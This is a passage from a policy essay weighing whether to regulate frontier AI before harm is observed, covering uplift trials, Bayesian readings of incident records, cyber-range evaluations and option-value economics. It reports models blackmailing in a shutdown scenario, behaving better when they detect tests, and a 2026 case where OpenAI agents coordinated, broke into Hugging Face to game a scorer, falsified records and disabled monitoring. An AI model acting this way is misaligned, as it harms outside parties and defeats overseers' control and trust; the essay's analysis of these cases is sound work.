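This weakens the view that novices will fail for lack of practical skill, whatever AI tells them. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that the simplest route to misusing biology needs only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports this, since more than half of the internet group learned cell culture, which experts had expected to be difficult. However, the 29 people who got the computer problem right may have been the ablest or most careful, so better advice might not have raised the others' success rate to 41 percent, and 17 of the 29 still failed.

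A trial of novices is also weak evidence about people who already have some training. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that experts in neighbouring fields might use AI to fill the gaps in their knowledge. These experts already know how to use a laboratory and would need much less help than a novice.

### How quickly a trial goes out of date

AI companies released four new frontier models while the laboratory trial was running, as one of the trial's senior authors noted in an essay that METR (2026) published in February, six months after the last session. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the mistakes that had held participants back.

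A finding that a model gives novices little help goes out of date faster than a finding that it helps them a lot, because the next model may help more. If a model already helps a lot, later models will probably help at least as much unless their developers add safeguards. The internet group's success rate may stay useful the longest, because people can compare future trials with it.

The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. The METR essay recommends running such a trial about every six months and using quicker tests in between. It accepts that a company might release a model before the next trial is finished, as long as the company could tighten the safeguards later. That would not work for an open model, because the company cannot recall it.

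### An experiment on blackmail

Unlike biological risk, which depends on people misusing a model, the risk of losing control depends on how the model itself behaves. In June 2025 Anthropic published an experiment on 16 models from several companies. Each model managed email at a fictional firm and read that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon. Other messages revealed that the executive was having an affair. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each threatened to expose the affair in 96 percent of runs. Blackmail almost disappeared when the researchers removed both the planned replacement and a conflict between the model's goal and the firm's.

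Nobody had told the models to blackmail anyone, so the experiment is good evidence that their training had not ruled it out. Anyone who predicts a catastrophe from this result must also assume that models would act similarly outside an invented story, that they would have enough power to do great damage, and that nobody would stop them.

Critics deny that the result generalises even to ordinary use. The researchers had closed off most of the harmless options and made the affair hard to miss. A model trained on a lot of fiction might simply have continued the story in the obvious way. Anthropic acknowledged that the scenario was artificial and said it knew of no such behaviour in real use.

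A month later, researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute compared studies of AI scheming with 1970s research on ape language. The psychologist Herbert Terrace had taught signs to a chimpanzee called Nim, but concluded from videotapes that Nim was mostly copying his teachers. The institute's researchers thought studies of AI scheming relied too heavily on anecdotes, often lacked proper controls, and attributed human motives to models too readily.

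These are good objections to treating 96 percent as an estimate of how often models blackmail people. They are weaker against the claim that models can do so, because one clear case is enough to establish that. Companies also use models in so many situations that some will resemble even a contrived test. The worried side gained some support in September 2026, when Anthropic raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk from misaligned models from very low to low, citing recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. But the agents in those incidents were not trying to avoid replacement, so the incidents do not confirm that the blackmail result generalises.

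### When a model recognises the test

In a variation of the experiment, Claude Opus 4 had to consider whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1 percent of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of the runs in which it concluded that it was being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that models now recognize tests more often, and that they also exploit loopholes in evaluations.

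Passing a safety test is weaker evidence that a model is safe if dangerous models often detect the test and behave well during it. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a model is dangerous. A safe model always passes her test, and a dangerous one fails it 90 percent of the time. If the model passes, she can lower her estimate to about 2 percent. But if a dangerous model detects the test half the time and then behaves well, it will pass 55 percent of the time, and a pass lowers her estimate only to about 12 percent.

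A model's awareness that it is being tested weakens a bad result less than a good one, since being watched gives a dangerous model little reason to misbehave. The model might still act out a villain's role if the scenario reads like a thriller, which is one of the critics' complaints about the blackmail experiment.

Researchers can make tests more realistic or look inside the model for signs that it recognises a test. In 2025 Anthropic suppressed some of the internal activity linked to recognising tests in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the model misbehaved somewhat more often, so its good behaviour had depended partly on recognising the test.

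### What four years without a catastrophe show

No AI system has caused mass casualties in the four years since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. People who would wait for observed harm before regulating can reasonably count this as evidence for their view, but we still need to ask how strong that evidence is.

If the annual risk of catastrophe, p, is constant, the chance of four years without a catastrophe is (1 − p)⁴. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, we can rule out any p that makes this chance less than 5 percent. Solving (1 − p)⁴ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 0.53, so the four years rule out only an annual risk above 53 percent, which hardly anyone had proposed.

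Another way to do the calculation is to ask how much the clean years should change someone's mind. Suppose a legislator starts with a 20 percent belief that frontier AI carries a 5 percent risk of catastrophe each year, and otherwise thinks the risk is negligible. If the dangerous hypothesis is true, the chance of four clean years is 0.95⁴, or about 81 percent. If it is false, the chance is practically 100 percent. By Bayes' rule, her belief should now be

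(0.20 × 0.81) / (0.20 × 0.81 + 0.80 × 1) ≈ 0.17

So four clean years lower her belief from 20 percent to about 17 percent. Lowering it to 5 percent would take roughly 30 clean years.

The clean record is even weaker evidence of safety if the risk grows with the models' abilities. Suppose that under the dangerous hypothesis the risk is 0.5 percent in the first year and doubles every year. The chance of four clean years is then about 93 percent, so her belief in that hypothesis falls only to 19 percent, even though it implies a risk of 8 percent in the fifth year.

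People can also use that reasoning to defend a bad theory, since they can always claim that the danger begins with the next model. Those who believe in a growing risk should therefore say what they expect to see and when. Casado's example of the 2024 election is useful because people had warned of a particular harm by a particular date, so its absence counted against them.

The absence of disasters is also strong evidence against a theory that implies they are common. If the annual risk under the legislator's hypothesis of danger had been 50 percent, four years without a disaster would have lowered her belief in it from 20 percent to less than 2 percent.

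If a theory of catastrophic risk predicts frequent smaller events, their absence is evidence against it. If AI had made it easy for novices to produce biological weapons, we would expect failed attempts, arrests and laboratory accidents before a pandemic. If such events happened once a year on average, the chance of seeing none in four years would be about 2 percent. But the absence of reports is evidence only if the authorities would have recognised AI's role and made it public.

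### Whether the evidence is biased

Casper and colleagues argue that a policy based only on existing evidence will neglect some dangers because that evidence is biased. They attribute this bias to factors including what companies choose to disclose, what is easy to measure, what has happened before and who pays for research.

Their example of selective disclosure is Bing Chat, an assistant that Microsoft introduced in February 2023 and that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), a table by a group that campaigns for stricter AI regulation, lists a human uplift trial for only one of seven leading companies, Anthropic. The table leaves out a trial with 100 participants that OpenAI had published in January 2024, but most of the companies had still reported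 little.

Companies sometimes publish bad news, however. Anthropic itself published the blackmail experiment, and alarming results can make a company look responsible or its models look powerful. Selective disclosure probably hides more danger than it exaggerates, but it could do either in any given case.

Critics of how AI risk is measured say that researchers study what is easy to test. Casper and colleagues cite work by Ren and others, which found that many tests meant to measure harmlessness mostly measured a model's general ability. In biology, though, this bias has exaggerated the danger. Multiple-choice tests were easier to run than laboratory trials, so for a long time they supplied most of the evidence. When researchers finally ran a large trial, its result persuaded several experts to lower their estimates of the risk.

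Casper and colleagues cite the space shuttle Challenger as a precedent. It flew successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986. By the method used above, nine successful flights rule out only a risk greater than 28 percent per flight, so the record was weak evidence of safety. But after earlier shuttle flights, engineers had found that hot gas was damaging the rubber seals in the booster rockets, and some of them warned against the launch. Managers discounted this evidence of danger, so the case is a better argument for taking near misses seriously than for distrusting evidence.

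Industry's influence on AI research is easy to demonstrate. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2023. Birhane and colleagues examined 100 influential machine learning papers and found that they emphasised performance far more than users' rights or ethical principles. It is harder to show that industry funding changes the findings. In medicine, a 2017 Cochrane review found that studies paid for by manufacturers were about 27 percent more likely to report that a drug or device worked. Nobody has a comparable figure for AI, but it would be surprising if funding had no effect there.

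Money from people worried about AI probably also influences research. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, has long been the largest private funder of work on catastrophic AI risk. Such donors rarely need to influence a result, because they can choose which questions and researchers to fund. An organisation that exists to prevent a danger is also in an awkward position if the danger turns out to be small. Casper and colleagues leave this out of their list of biases, although they criticise others for not disclosing industry ties.

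Later analysis of the laboratory trial shows how such a bias could work. Rodriguez and colleagues, from SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, looked for reasons why the trial might have underestimated what AI can do, and found good ones. But the trial might also overstate the danger, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and models without safety classifiers, neither of which an ordinary terrorist would have. A biosecurity group has less reason to investigate possible overstatement, just as an AI company has less reason to publicise that the models later improved.

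Technology companies have far more money than safety donors, so they probably have more influence on AI research as a whole. The balance is less clear in the small field that studies catastrophic risk. The laboratory trial had funders from both sides, including the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, and Sentinel Bio, which supports work on biosecurity. Each had one representative on the advisory board, and neither had authority over the design. Before the participants started work, the researchers registered the main outcome they would measure. The result surprised most of the specialists and superforecasters who had tried to predict it.

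## Whether evidence of danger comes early enough

A government that waits for evidence before regulating frontier models assumes that clear evidence will arrive before severe harm does, and that it will then be able to act in time. Cyberattacks are a good way to check both assumptions because testers can let a model attempt a complete attack on a simulated network, whereas they can't let novices build a real biological weapon.

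### From a weak network to a hardened one

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has tracked their hacking skills since 2023. In the spring of 2024, the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks. No model could complete any expert-level tasks before April 2025, but a year later Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed them 73 percent of the time.

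AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also describes a harder test on a simulated company network called The Last Ones. AISI estimated that a human would need 20 hours to complete the full 32-step attack. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, but the network was small and weakly defended, with nobody guarding it and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI wrote that it could not say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

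Shah's *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026) reports that a newer version of the model did better a month later. AISI meanwhile built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, had much stronger security and no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the results.

| Reported | Model | Simulated network | Successful runs |
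|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones (weakly defended) | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Newer version of Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Newer version of Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower (industrial) | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy (hardened) | None |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

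*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI and its partners had spent five months designing, building and securing the Zero Energy cyber range. The two OpenAI models beat it the first time AISI tried them. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer", wrote Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. It used about 73 million tokens (words or parts of words), less than the 100 million AISI had allowed each run in April, so a larger token allowance does not explain the improvement.

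*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists several ways in which the test was easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so the results show what the models can do, not what an ordinary customer could get from them. The network's computers had automatic protection, but no security team or AI system responded to the intrusion. The network also lacked the cloud services that most organisations use, and AISI had turned off a standard Windows protection for technical reasons. A setup error let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the machines meant to block them.

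These limits are serious, most of all the lack of defenders, because a real security team would have had many hours to notice a typical run. But some conditions also held the models back. AISI thought a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guiding the model could improve the results.

A separate evaluation on real software and hardware, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, found a smaller but still large improvement. GPT-6 Astra solved 39 percent of hard challenges, compared with 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the most difficult group.

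So far, evidence of dangerous hacking skill has come before any cyber catastrophe. Cyber is also one of the easiest fields for getting such evidence early, because a complete test costs a few hundred dollars once someone has built the network, compared with $1.9 million for the laboratory trial of novices.

### How fast California legislated

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and a year later signed SB 53, which took effect three months after that. By comparison, AISI reported on the weakly defended network in April 2026 and tested GPT-6.2 Astra on the hardened one about seven months later, in mid-November.

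Waiting for evidence of danger works only if a legislature, once it has evidence it accepts, can put a law into force before severe harm becomes possible. SB 53 took 15 months to come into force, counting from the veto. At that speed, a legislature that started work in April 2026 would have had a law in force in July 2027, eight months after the hardened network was compromised.

This comparison is rough. Beating a simulated network is not severe harm, so H may be much longer than seven months. California also spent part of the year after the veto getting advice from its expert group, and legislatures can move faster in an emergency. Governments can move faster still with powers they already have, as the US Commerce Department did in June 2026 when it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models.

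The length of H also depends on the standard of evidence. A legislature willing to act on a trend could have started in 2025, when models began to solve expert-level tasks. One that insisted on seeing a model beat a hardened network would have waited until December 2026, and one that insists on a catastrophe would still be waiting. A stricter standard therefore leaves less time to respond.

Opponents of SB 1047 can fairly reply that Lofgren was right about the models of 2024, which could barely hack at all. But the bill would have applied to future models too, and within two years an assessment of the 2024 models was almost useless.

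Another objection is that models with impressive test results have not caused disasters. Epoch AI, a research organisation, describes sceptics who noted that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests but caused no catastrophe when it launched. This is a reasonable answer to anyone who predicted immediate disaster, but it is weaker evidence about later models. A company may also release a dangerous model without disaster because the company's safeguards work.

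### The acceleration in OpenAI's loss figures

Waiting to regulate becomes riskier if AI progress speeds up after people have estimated how much time they have. In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text, of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, using text from the company's own code.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's loss figures. Loss fell at about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and at about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, the number of equally likely options the model was in effect choosing between shrank at about 2 percent a year in the first period and about 14 percent a year in the second.

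The finding is good evidence that the pace of improvement in OpenAI's basic training changed. It does not mean that OpenAI's models are becoming useful or dangerous seven times as fast, because loss does not measure what they learn through reinforcement learning. Two broader indices of capability do not show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR researchers have offered a hypothesis to explain the mismatch, which is that models differ in how much they gain from producing longer outputs.

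The fast rate may not last either. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI failed for two years to scale up this stage of training, then solved the problem and applied two years of research at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 in similar terms. If gw is right, the rate should drop once OpenAI has caught up, so another year at the new rate would be strong evidence against this explanation.

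The date of publication matters as much as the size of the change. The acceleration began around February, and outsiders learned of it in November. Nobody could have recognised it from the first new model alone, but OpenAI must have seen some of the later figures well before the public did. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as writing that publishing the figures "took some consideration" because they help competitors. Kaplan remarks that laboratories rarely share such data. A legislature waiting for evidence of an acceleration would therefore have got it late, and only because a company chose to release it.

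Better measures of the danger may be even harder for outsiders to get. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) plans to track AI's share of the work that goes into building new models, and any improvement in people's ability to monitor that work. AI companies hold most of the evidence on both. Cotra has argued from METR's study of Anthropic that, if the acceleration compounds, a "naive extrapolation" implies superintelligence within a year. That projection could easily be wrong, but if it is even roughly right, California would not have time to repeat the process that led to SB 53.

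### What OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face

The most important incident of 2026 for this debate happened in July, during an OpenAI capability evaluation. OpenAI had given tens of thousands of AI agents, each isolated from the others, difficult hacking problems. By mistake, some of the problems were impossible.

OpenAI later asked two employees of METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face and broke into its servers.

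The agents already had a way to work out the answers, and seem to have been trying mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the test so that they could fool the scoring system. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined anyway to help the group. Some gave up their own chance of passing to get information for the others. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), the agents built "a sprawling hierarchy" in which some assigned work to others.

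Agents also tried to falsify the records of what they had done. They succeeded, on a small scale, in about 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators checked. The falsification was aimed at the automatic scorer rather than at people, but people relied on the same records.

Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI did not find out its agents had broken into Hugging Face until a week afterwards. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July.

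The investigators worked at OpenAI for six days, took no payment and concentrated on events between 7 and 13 July. They did not examine earlier incidents during training or the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report, but they said that, apart from the removals they noted, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

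### Whether the break-in was observed harm

The break-in was an observed harm in the ordinary sense. A real company suffered an intrusion, and investigators traced it to particular AI agents in unusual detail. The danger of AI agents escaping control and attacking outsiders is no longer entirely theoretical.

However, nobody died, and the harm was far from the mass casualties that Lofgren and the trade groups wanted evidence of. The incident even fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. It was an observed harm of the kind people had warned about, but on a far smaller scale. Someone could accept everything in the investigators' report and still doubt that losing control of AI could be catastrophic.

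Supporters of precaution saw the incident as confirmation of their warnings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, calls it "exactly what has been predicted", on more levels at once than he had thought possible. He has a point, because people had long warned that AI systems given a goal might cheat, cooperate and hide the evidence. But the agents were trying to pass a test, and the investigators found no plan to escape human control permanently. The incident is therefore stronger evidence for warnings about the means an AI system might use than for warnings about its ultimate aims.

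The break-in is also awkward for supporters of if-then commitments, because a capability evaluation caused it. If a test can do harm, a developer needs some safeguards before knowing the result.

Supporters of rules that produce evidence can point out that outsiders know so much only because OpenAI cooperated. The company invited the investigators, chose the period they would examine and gave them more than a thousand transcripts. Wijk and colleagues call this an excellent precedent, but another company could refuse to follow it.

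People who would rely on existing law can reply that breaking into a company's computers was already illegal, that the damage was limited, and that better isolation of test systems might have prevented the break-in. Casado's proposal to regulate harmful uses of AI instead of its development is harder to apply to the incident, because no user had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face and the harm occurred while OpenAI was testing its models.

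### What followed the break-in

California's first formal response used existing powers. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) announced the subpoena at the end of September, a little over two months after OpenAI disclosed the attack. Bonta sued on 16 November.

In the suit, Bonta claims that OpenAI misled the public and endangered it by developing advanced models without necessary safeguards, which he considers a "public nuisance" under state law. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it had published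 detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

Bonta's office also claims that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give full details. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the complaint describes the company's response to subpoenas as "just a smattering of publicly available information" along with blog posts and redacted messages. No court has yet ruled on these allegations. If they are true, even a state with the power to issue subpoenas had trouble getting evidence after harm had occurred.

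*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the attorney general called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security. The lawsuit could put a version of the evidence dispute before a judge. A court deciding whether OpenAI should have foreseen the attack would have to consider what the company knew about its models before July, and whether that was enough to require better precautions.

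New laws are harder to trace to the break-in. The clearest change of position was OpenAI's request that California strengthen SB 53. In November, a California agency proposed safety standards in response to dozens of incidents, of which the break-in was the best known. Those standards still have to go through the legislature.

OpenAI also changed its models, and in September it wrote that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within the scope of its task. Two months later AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra, with its safeguards off, could break into a network that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed to break into. The newer model may be less likely to misbehave, but it could do more damage if it did.

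### A gradual warning or a series of missed ones

Optimists can argue that this is how a society should learn about a danger. Testers reported each step as models progressed from beginner tasks to expert ones, then to a weak network and a hardened one. When agents later attacked a real company, the damage was limited. Independent investigators published an account within seven weeks, the state sued within about four months, and the company involved asked for a stronger law. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the December results by telling organisations to reassess their defences at once, which required no new law.

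Pessimists can describe the same events as warnings that people explained away or that came too late. Sceptics discounted the Mythos results because no catastrophe had followed the release of a similar model. AISI's new network was no longer a challenge on the day AISI first tested the Astra models on it. OpenAI had seen earlier incidents during training but ran the July evaluation without enough isolation and missed the attack for a week. California sued after the harm had occurred, which would be no use if the harm were irreversible.

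Explaining away a finding can be reasonable. The loss figures may well reflect a single burst of catching up, and the conditions of the Zero Energy test limit what anyone can conclude from it. Explaining away findings becomes a problem when people give a different explanation for each result and never say which result would change their minds. AISI avoided this in April by saying what its test had left out and then building a network that included some of it.

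GPT-5.6 Sol is a stronger example for the pessimists. It failed every attempt on Zero Energy, yet agents running it took part in the July attack on a real company. The two results don't conflict, because those agents had help from hundreds of others, including some running a more persistent internal model. But a regulator who had seen only the failed runs would have underestimated what the model could help to do.

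On balance, the optimists have so far been right about the first half of the test, at least for cyberattacks, because clear warnings came before severe harm. Anyone willing to accept capability as evidence had a year or more of warnings. Officials did less well on the second half. They acted within months where they already had powers or needed only to give advice, but new rules took longer than models took to reach the next level of capability.

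The early warnings may also become less reliable. The July agents were easy to study partly because they were trying to fool a scoring program and left their reasoning in the transcripts. According to the complaint that Boone describes, OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts. A month later the company published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

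## When waiting for information is worth its cost

Waiting is sometimes better even when acting now looks better on average, because people cannot use what they learn later to change an irreversible decision. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value". Both sides in the dispute over AI rules can appeal to it, because they disagree about which decision is irreversible.

### The value of keeping a choice open

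Part of the theory comes from work on preserving wild land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and the French economist Claude Henry in the same year, studied irreversible development. They found that a government that expects to learn more about the land's value should be slower to build than a comparison of average costs and benefits would suggest.

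Suppose a dam would be worth 60 to the public, and the valley it would flood is equally likely to be worth 100 or 10, an average of 55. A government that must decide today should build. But suppose a survey would reveal the valley's true value within a year, and keeping the builders on hand for that year costs 5. If the government waits, it can keep the valley if it is worth 100 and build the dam if the valley is worth only 10. That averages 80, or 75 after the cost of the delay, which is better than the 60 from building now.

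Economists measure this benefit in two ways, and *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) explains how they are related. Arrow and Fisher's measure, the "quasi-option value", is the value of the information to a government that has already decided to wait. Here it is 20, because without the survey the government would build a year late and end up with 55 instead of 75. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, in a 1994 book on business investment, measured the net benefit of postponing, which is 15 here because it subtracts the cost of delay.

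The theory of irreversible investment explains why a firm may sensibly decide not to build a factory that looks profitable: if demand collapses after it builds, it can't get its money back. Bernanke (1980) stated in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* that a firm should make an irreversible investment only when deferring it would cost more than the information gained by waiting is worth.

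*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of when companies should adopt AI, cites earlier work on three conditions that a delay must meet to create an option. The person who waits must have a credible right to act later, a limit on how much they can lose in the meantime, and a real decision to make when the time comes. A legislature that postpones rules on frontier models may not meet the first two. A veto or a federal law could prevent it from acting later, and its losses have no obvious limit if the danger is catastrophic.

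### Irreversibility on both sides

Nobody can recall a model after its developer has published the weights. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that the weights of the leading open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, but a small cluster can run it afterwards. Even an unreleased model is hard to get rid of, because a government that deleted it might be unable to prove to a rival that no copies remained.

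Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. He lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. He considers five almost impossible to reverse, including the training or release of a catastrophically dangerous model and continued progress in training methods. He considers six difficult to reverse, such as the spread of untracked chips, and the other four reversible, such as AI companies' political influence.

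These ratings are his own judgements. Releasing a harmless model is also irreversible but does no damage. The argument for delay is strongest when nobody knows whether a model is dangerous and its developer wants to publish the weights. It is weaker when customers can use the model only through the developer's own computers, because the developer can switch it off.

Rules also cause losses that nobody can recover. The OECD points out that policies can require equipment with only one use, and gives fishing fleets as an example. A developer that builds a testing laboratory to comply with a law can't get the money back if the law turns out to be unnecessary. Repealing the law also wouldn't revive a startup that had closed or bring back patients who had died waiting for a product.

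Laws can also be hard to repeal, because auditors and lawyers earn money from them and large companies may like the protection from smaller competitors. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) argues that the effects of AI regulation may appear long afterwards and follow a path that small adjustments cannot undo. But governments sometimes back down, as the United States did over encryption. A legislature can repeal a bad law if enough members want to, but it cannot recall a model's weights once they are released. On balance, the worst mistakes with AI are harder to reverse than the worst mistakes in regulating it, although mistaken rules may be much more common.

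### Why learning more later can justify less caution now

Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, proved for some simple cases that the more a society expects to learn about a danger, the more cautious it should be now. For example, a planner who can turn farmland into highways but not back should pave less land at first if they expect better information later.

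Epstein found that the rule fails in other cases. Suppose someone must decide how much to save before learning what return the savings will earn. If they expect better information before they invest, they can put each pound saved to better use, which is a reason to save more. But they can also expect to be better off later, which is a reason to spend more today. For a common type of preferences, the net effect on saving depends on relative risk aversion, a measure of how strongly someone dislikes risk. The prospect of better information raises saving if this measure is below 1, lowers it if the measure is above 1, and has no effect at exactly 1.

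*Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) applied similar reasoning to a product that may be toxic, where the harm depends on how much people have consumed over time. It compared a society that expects scientists to learn more about the harm with one that doesn't. The first society can adjust its consumption later, so it may consume more today. But it will also respond strongly to what scientists discover, which makes its future less certain and gives it a reason to consume less today.

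Which effect is stronger depends partly on "prudence", a measure of how much people save to protect themselves against an uncertain future. If v(c) is the benefit people get from consuming an amount c, risk aversion is A = −v″/v′ and prudence is P = −v‴/v″. In the main cases that Gollier and his co-authors solved, the prospect of better science justifies more caution now only if P is at least 2A. With constant relative risk aversion γ, A is γ/c and P is (γ + 1)/c, so the condition holds only if γ is at most 1. Published estimates of γ range from 0.1 to 100, so we can't assume the condition holds.

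In a numerical example by Gollier and colleagues, with γ at 0.5, better information reduced today's consumption from 10 to 4, and to less than 2 if society could not remove the toxic product that had already built up. With γ at 2, better information increased consumption if society could remove the product, and had mixed effects if it could not. They cite the economist Charles Kolstad, who noted that spending on pollution control is also hard to reverse. When he added this to a model, it weakened the case for early precaution.

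A government that expects tests of AI models to improve quickly might therefore reasonably allow more releases now, because it will know when to tighten the rules. But the theory covers only how the prospect of learning changes the best policy, and a government might have other good reasons for strict rules. *The Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and the Irreversibility Effect* also argues that irreversibility favours caution in more cases than economists generally recognise. In climate economics, where researchers often use these models, *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) explains that fast learning can favour waiting, while slow learning and the risk of a sudden tipping point favour early action.

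### A worked example

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that frontier AI is dangerous. A government can adopt rules now, at an immediate cost of 10 and a later cost of 100. If the danger is real, the rules prevent a loss of 10,000. If AI turns out to be harmless, there is a probability r that the legislature repeals the rules in time to avoid the later cost.

A government that waits pays nothing at first. If the danger is real, it finds out in time with probability q, adopts the rules and pays 100. Otherwise it loses 10,000. The average costs are:

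- acting now: 10 + 10 + 90(1 − r)
- waiting: 0.1 × (100q + 10,000(1 − q))

In the first line, the first 10 is the immediate cost. The second is the later cost of 100 multiplied by the 10 percent chance that the government will need the rules. The last term is the cost of keeping rules that turned out to be unnecessary. Waiting is cheaper only if q is above a certain value:

| Chance of repeal if AI is harmless (r) | q needed if the loss is 10,000 | q needed if the loss is 1,000 |
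|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.899 | Waiting always wins |
| 0.5 | 0.944 | 0.389 |
| 1 | 0.990 | 0.889 |

With a loss of 10,000, waiting is better only if the government is very likely to learn in time, even if it could never repeal the rules. With a loss of 1,000, the choice depends much more on whether it could repeal them. People who think laws are permanent and people who think legislatures correct their mistakes can therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same estimate of the danger.

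A high q is hard to achieve because evidence must appear before the harm, enough legislators must accept it, and the rules must take effect in time. If each step has a 90 percent chance, given that the earlier ones have happened, q is only about 0.73. The record on cyberattacks suggests that evidence can appear before the harm and the rules can still take effect too late.

This also shows how much a rule that produces evidence could be worth. If a duty to report test results raised q from 0.5 to 0.9, it would cut the average cost of waiting from 505 to 109, enough to justify a fairly expensive reporting system. But with r at 0.5, acting now costs only 65, so reporting would have to raise q to nearly 0.95 before waiting cost less.

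The most important assumption is that the rules work. If no rule could prevent the loss, acting early would just add 65 to it. If rules work half the time, whether the government adopts them early or late, the threshold for q falls only slightly, from 0.944 to 0.888. But if early rules fail half the time because legislators don't yet understand the danger, while later rules always work, the threshold falls to 0.439, which makes the case for waiting much stronger. If the government can then correct its early rules for free when the evidence arrives, the threshold returns to 0.888. Newsom's objection that SB 1047 aimed at the wrong models is therefore a stronger argument against a law that is hard to amend.

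With r at 0.5 and a loss of 10,000, waiting is the better choice whenever the chance of danger is below about 0.6 percent, even if the government would never learn in time. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate of extinction risk was above this threshold among AI experts and below it among superforecasters. However, extinction would be a far larger loss than 100 times the cost of some rules, and a larger loss lowers the threshold.

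The example also assumes that the rules don't make AI more dangerous, for instance by giving an advantage to less careful developers abroad. It leaves out any information that people would get from using unregulated AI. If either effect is large, the case for waiting is stronger than in this example.

### Acemoglu and Lensman's argument for slow adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, built one of the first economic models of how quickly society should adopt a technology like AI while still learning how dangerous it is. In the model, each sector of the economy can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may eventually cause a disaster that damages every sector using it, and some of those sectors cannot switch back to the old technology.

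Each year without a disaster makes it slightly less likely that one will ever happen. Acemoglu and Lensman write μ for the probability that a disaster will ever happen and λ for the rate at which one would arrive if it were coming. Until a disaster happens, μ falls at the rate λμ(1 − μ). In their numerical example, μ starts at 20 percent, and a disaster, if coming, would take 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without one, μ would be about 8 percent.

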